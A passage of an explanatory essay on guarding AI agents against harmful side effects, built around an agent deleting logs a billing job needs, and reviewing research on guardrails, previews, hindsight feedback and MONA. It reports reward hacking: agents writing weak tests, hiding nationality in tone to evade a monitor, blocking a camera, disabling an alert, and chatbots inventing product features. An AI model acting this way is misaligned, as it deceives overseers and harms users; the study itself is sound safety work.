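In our example, the billing job fails at the first stage, and the administrator restores the folder within minutes, then can point the job at the new storage and continue. On day 60 the auditors still have their records, and nobody had to predict the audit. The main advantage of proceeding in stages is that it can limit harms the check missed.

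| Response | If the warning is right | If the warning is a false alarm | If the check missed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the agent | The agent may delete the logs anyway | The agent can go ahead | The agent deletes the logs |
| Block, then revise or replan | The logs stay | A harmless deletion has to wait | The agent deletes the logs |
| Ask a human | The human can refuse | The human loses some time | The agent deletes the logs, unless humans review every plan |
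| Proceed in stages | Someone restores the logs | The company pays for storage | Someone restores the logs, if they notice in time |

The last entry depends on how long the undo option lasts. If the agent puts the logs in a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, the company can recover from the billing failure but not from the failed audit. Staging also has drawbacks. In this plan, the disk stays full until day 3, and if the logs contain customers' addresses, the company has to protect them in another place.

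*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that an agent can reverse completely, such as ticking a box in a form it hasn't submitted, from actions it can only compensate for. An agent that sends a mistaken notification can send a correction, but people have still read the first message. The paper lists deleting account archives among its examples of irreversible actions. Its proposed interface marks the effects it can't undo, so that users don't assume an "undo" button will restore everything. On the log server, restoring the folder a week late would bring back the files, but customers would still have received their invoices late.

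Restoring the agent does not restore the server. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. An agent restored to day 0 would have no record of deleting the logs, but they would still be gone. If it had also sent a payment, it might pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions a system that guards against this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what the agent may retry.

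Several systems prepare to undo agents' actions if needed. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that writes a compensating action for each step when it sets up the work, then runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. Another system records everything the agents have done, and a separate undo agent works backward through the list. In the first system, a language model writes the recovery logic, so it would be sensible to test the recovery in a copy of the environment before relying on it.

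POLAR gives each action a graded score for how reversible it is and rejects actions that score too low. But deleting a worthless cache is as irreversible as deleting the logs. A low score is therefore a better reason to check an action carefully than to forbid it.

### Advice and blocking in a direct comparison

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, compares advice with blocking. Four language models served as agents: GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In the main test, each agent's own model also made the predictions. As in SafePred, it described the next situation and summarised later risks.

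The agents worked in three settings. In the first, they had no predictor. In the second, they could consult one at any time and were free to ignore it. In the third, a guard checked each eligible action, blocked it if the predicted risk was too high, and sent feedback so that the agent could propose another. In all three, the environment's ordinary permissions still applied and the agents still used their own reasoning.

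One environment was HarnessAudit, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It has 210 office-style tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task has rules about which tools and files an agent may use and what information it may share, and hidden logs record violations. Liu and colleagues found that agents usually chose a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong file or record. The log deletion is a similar mistake, an ordinary command applied to the wrong folder.

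The other environment was IS-Bench, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), which has 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. It checks safety during the task as well as at the end. For example, if a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine even though the apple has touched the dirt.

Zhao and colleagues graded the digital tasks with three scores from 0 to 100. Safety adherence fell with each recorded violation, up to a cap. Action validity measured whether the agent used suitable tools on the right things without unnecessary steps. Task completion gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. For the household tasks, the main safety measure was confirmed safe success, the share of scored runs in which the agent completed the task and passed all the safety checks.

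| Agent | Digital tasks: safety adherence (no predictor / advice / blocking) | Digital tasks: completion (no predictor / advice / blocking) | Household tasks: confirmed safe success (no predictor / advice / blocking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
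| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

On digital tasks, blocking raised safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM's safety adherence rose the most, but its task completion fell by 8.4 points. Qwen's safety adherence rose by 8.3 points, and its task completion fell by only 1.2. Action validity changed by less than three points for every agent.

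Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen with predictions from other models, they reported a separate baseline without a predictor for each comparison. These baselines should have been the same, but they ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. In the same test, blocking raised Qwen's adherence by 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and by 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both less than when Qwen made its own predictions.

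The household results are harder to interpret. Confirmed safe success rose for Gemini and fell for the other three models, but Qwen's fall was a single run, from 37 of 161 to 36. Gemini's percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without a predictor and 31 in 94 with blocking. If those counts are right, the number of safe successes hardly changed, and the rate rose because far fewer runs received a score. The rates can also vary for reasons other than the predictor's advice. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate was 5.5 points lower in the advice setting than without a predictor, even though it never consulted the predictor.

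Blocking also lowered task success (ignoring safety) in the household tasks by 3.5 to 4.5 points for every agent except Qwen, whose success rate stayed the same. The share of attempted actions that failed rose from 6.1% to 12.7% for GPT-5.6-Terra but fell from 21.8% to 17.0% for Qwen.

Optional advice helped little. Safety adherence rose for two agents and fell for two. On digital tasks, the agents consulted the predictor at least once in 25% to 47% of runs. They then changed their next action 88% to 95% of the time, but the reported rate of changes from an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%. (These rates have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied together.)

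Both forms of prediction used more computation. Digital tasks took about 135,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) each without a predictor, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with blocking. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a predictor on digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

Even where blocking clearly helped, the comparison doesn't show that prediction was the reason. The guard checked each action against safety policies and could stop it. A guard that applied those policies only to the present situation might achieve much of the same benefit. Testing this would require a fourth setting with the same policies and power to block, but no prediction. Lu and colleagues had already shown that agents can become safer without a separate predictor. Asking agents to identify hazards before planning raised safety by 9.3% on average,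 but lowered task success by 9.4%.

### Accuracy and recall

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recordings of earlier runs. Seven models received a run's history up to some point and the agent's next action, and predicted whether a particular step would break a safety rule. That step could be the next action or a later one, up to the sixth action on digital tasks and the third on household tasks.

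Many of the models had high accuracy but weak recall. This can happen when most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Harmless | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The checker is right about 950 of the 1,000 actions, so its accuracy is 95%, the same as that of a checker that never flags anything. It catches 10 of the 50 harmful actions, so its recall is 20%. Of its 20 warnings, 10 are correct, so its precision is 50%.

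Now suppose a second checker catches 40 of the 50 harmful actions and raises 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 89%, but its recall is 80%. If a missed harmful action does the company 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the first checker's mistakes do 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 units of harm and the second checker's do 10 × 20 + 100 = 300, so the second is much better for this company despite its lower accuracy.

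A checker can also flag the right action for the wrong reason. If it blocks the log deletion on the grounds that the agent lacks permission, the agent may ask for permission and try again. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured what they call risk consistency, the share of harmful or flagged actions for which the prediction named at least one rule that the action broke. The table has 60 such actions. If the checker named a correct rule for 8 of its 10 correct warnings, its risk consistency would be 8/60, or about 13%.

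Recall and risk consistency often fell beyond the first step, even when accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively steady when it predicted the later step directly, and some models recovered at later steps on household tasks. Rollouts were not reliably better than direct predictions. For example, when Qwen3.5-27B was given the full rules, its rollouts had higher accuracy at the sixth step but lower recall.

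These results combine two kinds of error. To predict whether the agent's third action will break a rule, the model has to guess what the agent will do in its second and third actions, as well as what those actions will cause. Suppose a predictor detects 90% of harmful actions when it knows what the action is, but guesses each later action correctly only 80% of the time. If every wrong guess makes it miss the harm, its recall at the sixth step is

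0.90 × 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.29.

Recall has fallen from 90% to 29%, even though the predictor predicts the consequences of actions just as well at every step. Researchers could separate errors in predicting the agent's later actions from errors in predicting their results by giving the predictor the actions the agent actually took and asking only about the results.

For the log server, the test is relevant if an agent compresses the logs and might later delete the archive, because part of the problem is guessing the agent's next actions. But the billing failure follows from the deletion even if the agent does nothing more, so a test based on whether the agent's later actions break rules doesn't measure how well a model predicts that failure.

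### What happens when the feedback is wrong

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictor's feedback to see whether agents used its content. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or garbled its key words. In a fifth version, they reversed the prediction, so the guard received a high risk for actions predicted to be safe and a low risk for actions predicted to be dangerous. They also tried feedback from actually running each action in a separate copy of the environment.

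These are some of the results for Qwen on the digital tasks. The last column, which is not in the paper, is adherence times completion, divided by 100.

| Feedback | Verdict on the action | Safety adherence | Task completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64 |
| Normal | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70 |
| Unrelated explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 | 64 |
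| Reversed prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12 |
| Trial in a copy | From the trial | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66 |

Safety adherence was higher with an unrelated explanation than with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents can become safer without making proper use of the prediction. That is true, but in four of the five alterations the guard kept its original verdict on each action, so it could still block the deletion of the logs even if its explanation was about something else. The safety gains that remained may therefore come from the block, which still depends on the prediction being right.

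Qwen's task completion fell by 10.5 points when it wasn't given a useful reason for the block, which suggests that it used the explanation. Similarly, an agent that knows only that it can't delete the logs may give up or try the wrong thing next. Telling it about the billing job lets it look for files that billing doesn't need.

Agents also responded differently to changes in the explanation. Removing it, garbling it or replacing it with unrelated text raised GLM's adherence and lowered its completion. Unrelated text had the same effect on Qwen. With Gemini, all three changes lowered both adherence and completion, as one would expect if the agent used the explanation to choose safer actions.

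The reversed prediction gave Qwen its highest safety adherence in the table because the guard now blocked harmless actions. Most actions are harmless, so Qwen could hardly do anything. Gemini reached a perfect adherence of 100 with the reversed prediction, but its task completion was 4.7. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, so a safety score means little unless we also know how much work the agent did. For this reason, HarnessAudit's overall score multiplies safety by a measure of performance.

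The combined column is a rough version of the same idea. It falls from 64 with no predictor to 12 with the reversed prediction. Normal blocking raises it for all four agents, by between 1.5 points (GPT-5.6-Terra) and 5.9 points (Qwen). This suggests that blocking helps modestly on digital tasks, although multiplying two averages can hide differences between individual runs.

### Why safe steps can make an unsafe sequence

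Trying each action in a copy of the environment should give better evidence than a language model's prediction. With Gemini, this raised adherence from 72.2 under normal blocking to 82.4 and slightly raised completion. But it made Qwen and GLM no safer, and all three agents still committed violations.

Some of these violations may have come from actions the guard didn't check or rules the copy didn't test. But even a perfect test of each action can miss a harm that comes from the sequence. Suppose the agent pauses the billing job, moves the logs to another disk, updates the job's settings and reports that it has finished. Pausing the job for a few minutes is harmless, and so are the other two changes. The harm comes from never restarting the job, an omission that isn't part of any proposed action.

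In IS-Bench, 75.8% of the household risks require the agent to do something after a risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking. A guard that only examines proposed actions can't catch a forgotten step, because the agent never proposes it. The guard also needs to keep a list of what the agent still has to do and check it before accepting the task as finished.

Small risks also add up over many steps. If each action has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed violation, a run of 50 actions has about a 39% chance of at least one. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of actions agents carried out, so a guardrail that makes an agent take more steps could lose some of its benefit.

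### How agents misuse predictions

Recordings of individual runs give some idea of how agents respond to predictions. In one case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent about to file a compliance report consulted the predictor because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no risk, so the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, which the benchmark recorded as a violation. In another case, an agent had already verified the claims in a document it was about to publish, so a zero-risk prediction only confirmed a reasonable decision. Both agents took the prediction as confirmation, but only the second had good evidence before consulting the predictor.

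Useful advice can still fail if the agent can't carry it out. In one household case, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow the strip to be switched off. The agent again proposed pouring the water. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its output described the strip as still live. The guard allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task. The danger hadn't changed, so the guard should have blocked the second proposal too, or asked a human.

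*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with much better predictions. It tested nine models on tasks that included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes to their goals and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the prediction was correct as long as the agent asked the right question.

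Agents varied widely in how often they used the copy. Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of tasks, GPT-5 in 20.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 6.6%. In a second set of tasks, agents answered questions about images and could ask a video model to generate possible scenes. GPT-5 never did so, and only the two Llama models did in more than 10% of cases.

Access to the copy didn't reliably improve results. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the copy most, fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 rose only from 47% to 48% overall. It improved more on the frozen lake, where one wrong step ends the attempt, going from 77% to 89%. These tests measured task success, not safety, but they show that an agent can fail to benefit from correct predictions.

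Agents often overreacted to what they saw in the simulation. They kept making new plans without carrying any of them out, or got stuck in loops. Agents that simulated more often tended to do worse, though this may be because agents simulate more when a task is hard. However, results also got worse when Qian and colleagues told agents to simulate before every action.

A narrower rule, requiring predictions only before actions the agent can't undo, might work better. In the online shopping experiment by Li and colleagues, agents simulated only the checkout, which was irreversible, and a few checks improved their results. On the log server, the company could require a prediction before any permanent deletion and let the agent list files or read settings without one.

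Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to use a simulation to confirm a single guess. On the image questions, an agent that guessed wrong could request a scene that matched its guess and become more confident in the mistake. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results. For example, the log server's agent could delete the logs in one copy, delete the cache in a second and move the logs to another disk in a third, then run the billing job in all three.

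## Asking a human to judge the predicted consequences

An agent that can't tell whether a predicted change is acceptable can ask a person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an AI that would do this, which he called a genie with a preview. A genie, in his terms, carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A genie with a preview shows the user the likely outcome and asks for confirmation before it starts. A sovereign, Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-range goals without waiting for commands, could also have a preview.

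On the log server, the preview might show that the deletion will free 40 GB and that the billing job will fail on day 3. The administrator reads this and rejects the deletion. This works only if the administrator understands the preview, notices what it leaves out, and can judge the effects it describes.

### What a preview demands of its reader

Some coding agents ask people to approve a command without explaining its effects. In *Add "Explain" to shell command approval*, a request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes having to choose between running a command once, always allowing it and skipping it. When a command combines several unfamiliar tools, the user has to look up each part and guess whether the whole does what they intended. The requested explanation would help with a mistyped path, but it wouldn't reveal the billing failure, because nothing in the command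 refers to billing.

Joseph Humfrey wrote a program for his app Substage that works out what a command will do before the command runs. Before a batch rename, for example, Substage shows which names would change and whether the command would overwrite, create or delete any files. For the log deletion, such a list would be very long and, like a dry run, would cover only the immediate effect. The administrator would learn more from one sentence saying that customers won't get their invoices this week.

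A short report has to leave things out, and the reader may not know what is missing. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, points out that a genie would have to summarise a large and complicated future in a short conversation. If the genie broadly understands what people want, its remaining mistakes are probably subtle, so it would have to draw the user's attention to them. It can do that only when it suspects the user might object. If it is wrong about the user's values and doesn't know where, the preview is unlikely to help.

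The stalled audit is a problem of this kind, except that the agent lacks a fact instead of misunderstanding a value. It would help if the preview also listed what the agent had checked. If the list included the scheduler and the settings files but not the finance department's calendar, the administrator would know to call that department.

Some effects are hard to judge even when the report is complete. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, an essay about training AIs to be helpful and keep people in control, compares human judgement to a translator's skill. Translators know much more than they can explain, and they can use that knowledge only on the kind of material they learned from, which is whole sentences in context. They lose much of their skill when given isolated words. Similarly, an administrator asked about twenty small details separately, such as whether job 14 may run without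 input, might approve each one and still object to the whole plan, but the whole plan may be too long to read.

People may be unable to judge an effect they haven't seen before. Suppose the agent proposes to replace the logs with a summary written by a language model. The administrator has never seen auditors work from such a summary and can't say whether they would accept it. An auditor could probably answer, so the preview should go to whoever has the relevant experience. If nobody has experienced the effect, there may be no one who can judge it.

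In the discussion below the essay, someone described an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a competent agent should avoid this mistake, but that misjudgements of this kind are unavoidable in general. He distinguished them from an AI hiding the hacking because it knows the user would object, which he thought designers had a much better chance of preventing. In the log server example, the agent would be making a mistake if it left out an audit it had never heard of, but it would be deceiving its overseer if it left out the billing failure because the administrator would refuse.

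### How many previews people can read

Consulting people once a day might barely hinder an AI, as *Superintelligence 15* notes, but waiting for approval of every small decision could make it extremely slow. Companies might then prefer AIs that ask fewer questions, especially if the questions are mostly about unlikely disasters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky put figures on the problem in the comments on his article *Low impact*. He imagined a team of ten checkers, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy. Together they can look at

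10 × (4 + 40) = 440 items a day.

If the AI ranks the catastrophes it predicts by probability and the real one comes 1,000th, nobody looks at it, even if a checker would have recognised it at once. The company would need 23 checkers to reach number 1,000, and they might then give it only a quick check.

Long lists of flagged actions are hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 5 of them harmful, and an automatic check flags 90% of the harmful actions and 4% of the harmless ones. The check would flag about 404 actions a day, of which only 4 or 5 would be harmful.

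| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 400 | 9,595 | 9,995 |

On an average day, reviewers receive about 400 false alarms and 4 or 5 correct warnings. Only about one flagged action in 90 is harmful, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time. That makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive.

Yudkowsky's ten checkers could give nearly all of these actions a quick check, but only 40 a detailed one. If a quick check sends half of the harmful actions on to a detailed check, and a detailed check recognises 90% of those, the team stops

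4.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 2

of the day's 5 harmful actions. Now suppose engineers adjust the automatic check so that it flags only 70% of harmful actions but also only 0.3% of harmless ones. It flags about 34 actions a day, the team checks every one in detail, and it stops 3.5 × 0.9, or about 3. The adjusted check misses more harmful actions, but people stop more of them. With a small team of reviewers, a lower false alarm rate can therefore be worth some loss of recall.

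### Could an agent learn what people would object to?

An agent that could predict people's answers wouldn't have to ask so often. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in the same comments. Yudkowsky's article considers building an AI that changes as little as possible. He hoped "have fewer side effects" might be a simple idea an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of every bad effect would be long and probably have gaps.

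Christiano called listing every forbidden effect a straw alternative. He proposed instead that the agent learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoid making them. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many changes, but it could still behave well if it handled this uncertainty properly, presumably by avoiding those changes or asking about them.

He then argued that such an agent should do at least as well as one that people had first taught an impact measure. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important. If 1% of big changes are important, it can at least give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict no worse than this crude rule, and may find better clues. Christiano also thought learning had a better track record than definitions written by hand, and that "low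 impact" was unlikely to have a clean definition.

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant a fixed list either. He was concerned that the training would fail to teach the whole category of things to avoid. He expected any check strong enough to catch disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because a limited AI wouldn't know enough to tell disasters from everything else. He gave the figures for the ten checkers in the same reply.

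Yudkowsky also worried that nobody would know what the agent had learned. An image classifier can be right about ordinary photographs and still mistake a carefully chosen pattern of static for a familiar object. Similarly, an agent might learn an odd version of "big change" that works in training and fails once it can do new things. He argued that if people understood the core of low impact, they could be more confident about what the agent would do with new options. Christiano asked whether the real disagreement was that an agent might be able to learn the "big change" rule but rely instead on another clue that works better in simple settings and worse elsewhere.

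Christiano's argument sets a minimum standard for a good learner, at least in situations like those it learned from. But an agent can meet that standard and still ask too many questions. If it predicts 1,000 big changes a day and 10 are important, the crude rule gives each of the 1,000 the same 1% chance of being important. Asking about all of them would take more than twice as many checks as Yudkowsky's team can do, and asking about none would miss all 10 important ones.

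This supports Yudkowsky's worry about attention, but it counts equally against an impact measure written by hand, which would flag the same 1,000 changes. His worry about what the agent has learned is a better reason to prefer an explicit measure, because good answers in training aren't enough evidence about unfamiliar situations. Still, a simple definition of low impact may not exist, and the measures researchers have tried so far have each needed special baselines or other repairs.

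Neither of them had data on how many false alarms a learned predictor would raise, and that number probably matters more than anything else in the exchange. On the log server, the number would depend on what the agent learned from. If administrators have always approved deleting old logs, the agent will predict that they won't mind this time either.

### Ranking effects for review

Yudkowsky also suggested a fallback in case an impact measure can't distinguish welcome effects from unwelcome ones. The AI could list a plan's large effects in order of size, and its operators could decide which to allow. If the AI's task were to cure cancer, the list would include a larger population, and the operators would approve it. With a sound measure, the operators would know about every large effect.

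The order depends on what the measure counts as large. Here are three predicted effects of the log deletion, with invented figures:

| Effect | Data changed | Staff time to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Programs write new files into the free space | 30 GB | None |
| The billing job produces no invoices | 0.01 GB | 6 hours |
| Auditors can't trace payments | None | 200 hours |

Ranking the effects by amount of data puts the harmless one first and the stalled audit last. Ranking them by staff time reverses the order, but somebody first has to estimate how much trouble each effect would cause people. Christiano's learned predictor could supply that estimate. A company could also combine the two approaches, ranking effects by how likely people are to object and reserving some checks for very large changes that the predictor rates as harmless. Those checks would offer some protection if the predictor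 had learned the wrong thing.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

People also judge consequences when they train an AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People who rate an answer before its consequences occur are rating what they expect to happen, and the answer can influence that expectation. On the log server, an administrator who reads "40 GB freed, no problems found" might rate the agent highly on day 0 and regret it on day 3. An agent trained on day-0 ratings could learn to write reassuring reports.

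Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to remove this incentive. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give a rating. In the main test, a shop's chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot knows all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer makes a decision, learns from the simulation whether the chosen product has the required feature, and then rates the chatbot.

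Liang and colleagues measured how good each decision really was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores

price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid.

If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

For each type of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between chatbots. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. With one training method, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' decisions scored −0.71. A chatbot trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome received a satisfaction rating of 0.41, and its customers' decisions scored 0.18. The first chatbot had learned to please customers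 by claiming that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then tried two chatbots on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 just after deciding and again after learning the outcome.

| Chatbot trained on | Satisfaction before outcome | Satisfaction after outcome | Decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

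Before the outcome, people were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so their ratings at that point didn't help identify which one was misleading them.

This is good evidence that feedback after an outcome can be more reliable, but the shopping task made outcomes easy to predict. A product either has the feature or lacks it, and the answer was already in a table. A simulation of the log deletion, by contrast, would have to predict the audit. Another limitation is that the training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check, the model's preference matched that of most participants in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample.

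The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference in value between two AIs is wrong by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − *γ*).

With daily steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. The error could still be 54 after 60 days, but it is below 5 after 300 days.

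People can misjudge an outcome even after seeing it. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust. The outcome contained no information about the other dishwashers, so the customer had no reason to give the chatbot a bad rating. An administrator who sees only the simulated result of one plan could similarly approve a deletion that works, without learning that clearing a cache would have been easier and safer.

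### Rewarding what an overseer can foresee

Feedback based on outcomes carries another risk when an agent takes several steps. Suppose the company rewards its agent for freeing space and penalizes it for every complaint in the following week. The agent could switch off the alert that reports billing failures, then delete the logs. If nobody notices the failure in time to complain, the agent gets the full reward. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for something its designers wouldn't want. Here it takes two steps, because switching off the alert earns nothing until the agent also deletes the logs.

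Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method meant to remove this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the reward it brings now and all the rewards that follow:

reward now + *γ* × next reward + *γ*² × the reward after that + …

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

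reward now + overseer's approval of this step.

The approval depends on how useful the overseer expects the step to be, not on what actually happens later. Switching off the alert therefore earns the agent approval only if the overseer can see a good reason for it, no matter how few complaints would follow.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate, better set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set.

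In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh woman's finances more favourably than an English woman's identical finances, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

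The third setting was a gridworld in which a camera ended the run when it saw a box fall into a hole. An agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera with one box so it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These tests were small and designed to make reward hacking possible and easy to observe. Two of them had only two steps. The tests show that MONA can remove the incentive to reward hack, but they don't measure how often this would matter in ordinary work.

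#### Why the approval must not depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on a simulated result. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the copy also responded to the tone. They cite this as a weakness of hindsight feedback, including the kind Liang and colleagues use.

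The two studies address different problems, though. Liang and colleagues study a chatbot that misleads an evaluator in a single conversation. MONA does not prevent this, because an agent can still earn approval by making one step sound better than it is. Judging in hindsight helps expose a false claim, but it can also reward an agent for arranging an outcome that only looks good. On the log server, a simulation would show that "no problems found" was false, unless the agent had first switched off the alert the simulation used to detect problems.

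Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the approval, from safest to least safe. The overseer can approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this is very restrictive. They expect that the best choice will more often be for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult better forecasters, but they might predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating. Basing approval on simulated results is less safe, and basing it on real results provides no more protection than ordinary reinforcement learning.

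Each step also has to be small enough for a human to judge, because MONA removes the incentive to spread a trick over several steps but not the incentive to hide it inside one. For example, if an agent submits a 300-line clean-up script as a single step, the script can both switch off the alert and delete the logs.

#### What MONA gives up

Overseers can't approve a good plan for reasons they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood how good it was. An overseer would probably have given it little approval, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

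Two first steps that an agent might take on the log server illustrate the drawback. Each loses 1 point now and leads to 10 points later, with no discount for the delay, and the overseer sees no use for either.

| First step | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganise files so that next week's compression saves much more space | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Switch off an alert so that nobody reports a failure | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

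Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages both steps. MONA encourages neither, so the company avoids the hidden failure but loses the extra space. In general, the size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible plan if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval is based on how well that expert would do from each situation. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak for the protection to be worth the loss.

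The agent could recover some of the loss by explaining its plan. If it tells the overseer why reorganising the files will help, the overseer may approve the step, and the agent can learn to take it. But this also rewards the agent for being persuasive, so the overseer should try the compression on a few files before accepting the explanation.

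## Why a plan chosen to pass the check is harder to catch

An agent that earns approval for persuasive explanations will tend to propose plans that look good to its overseer. An agent that drafts many plans and keeps only those that pass the check can end up doing something similar, even if it isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### What selection does to a miss rate of 5%

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans for freeing 40 GB, and 100 of them would do serious harm. The check passes every harmless plan and misses 5% of the harmful ones, so 9,900 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones get through. If the agent picks one of these at random, the chance that it is harmful is

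5 / 9,905 ≈ 1 in 2,000.

Suppose the agent scores each plan on how much space it frees and how little work it takes, then runs the plan with the highest score. If the five missed plans score highest, the agent runs a harmful plan every time, even though the check is as accurate as before.

This matters even if the agent doesn't compare all the plans. Suppose it draws some of the passing plans at random and runs the one that scores highest. If each of the five missed plans outscores every harmless one, the chance of harm is the chance that the agent draws at least one of the five.

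| Passing plans the agent compares | Chance that it runs a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| All 9,905 | 100% |

These figures depend heavily on how the missed plans score. If the score is unrelated to harm, the highest-scoring plan is no more likely to be harmful than a random one. If harmful plans tend to do the task badly, choosing the highest-scoring plan makes the agent safer. But harmful plans often have an advantage, because they skip work that a safe plan requires. Deleting the logs takes one command, while finding 40 GB of files that nobody needs could take an hour.

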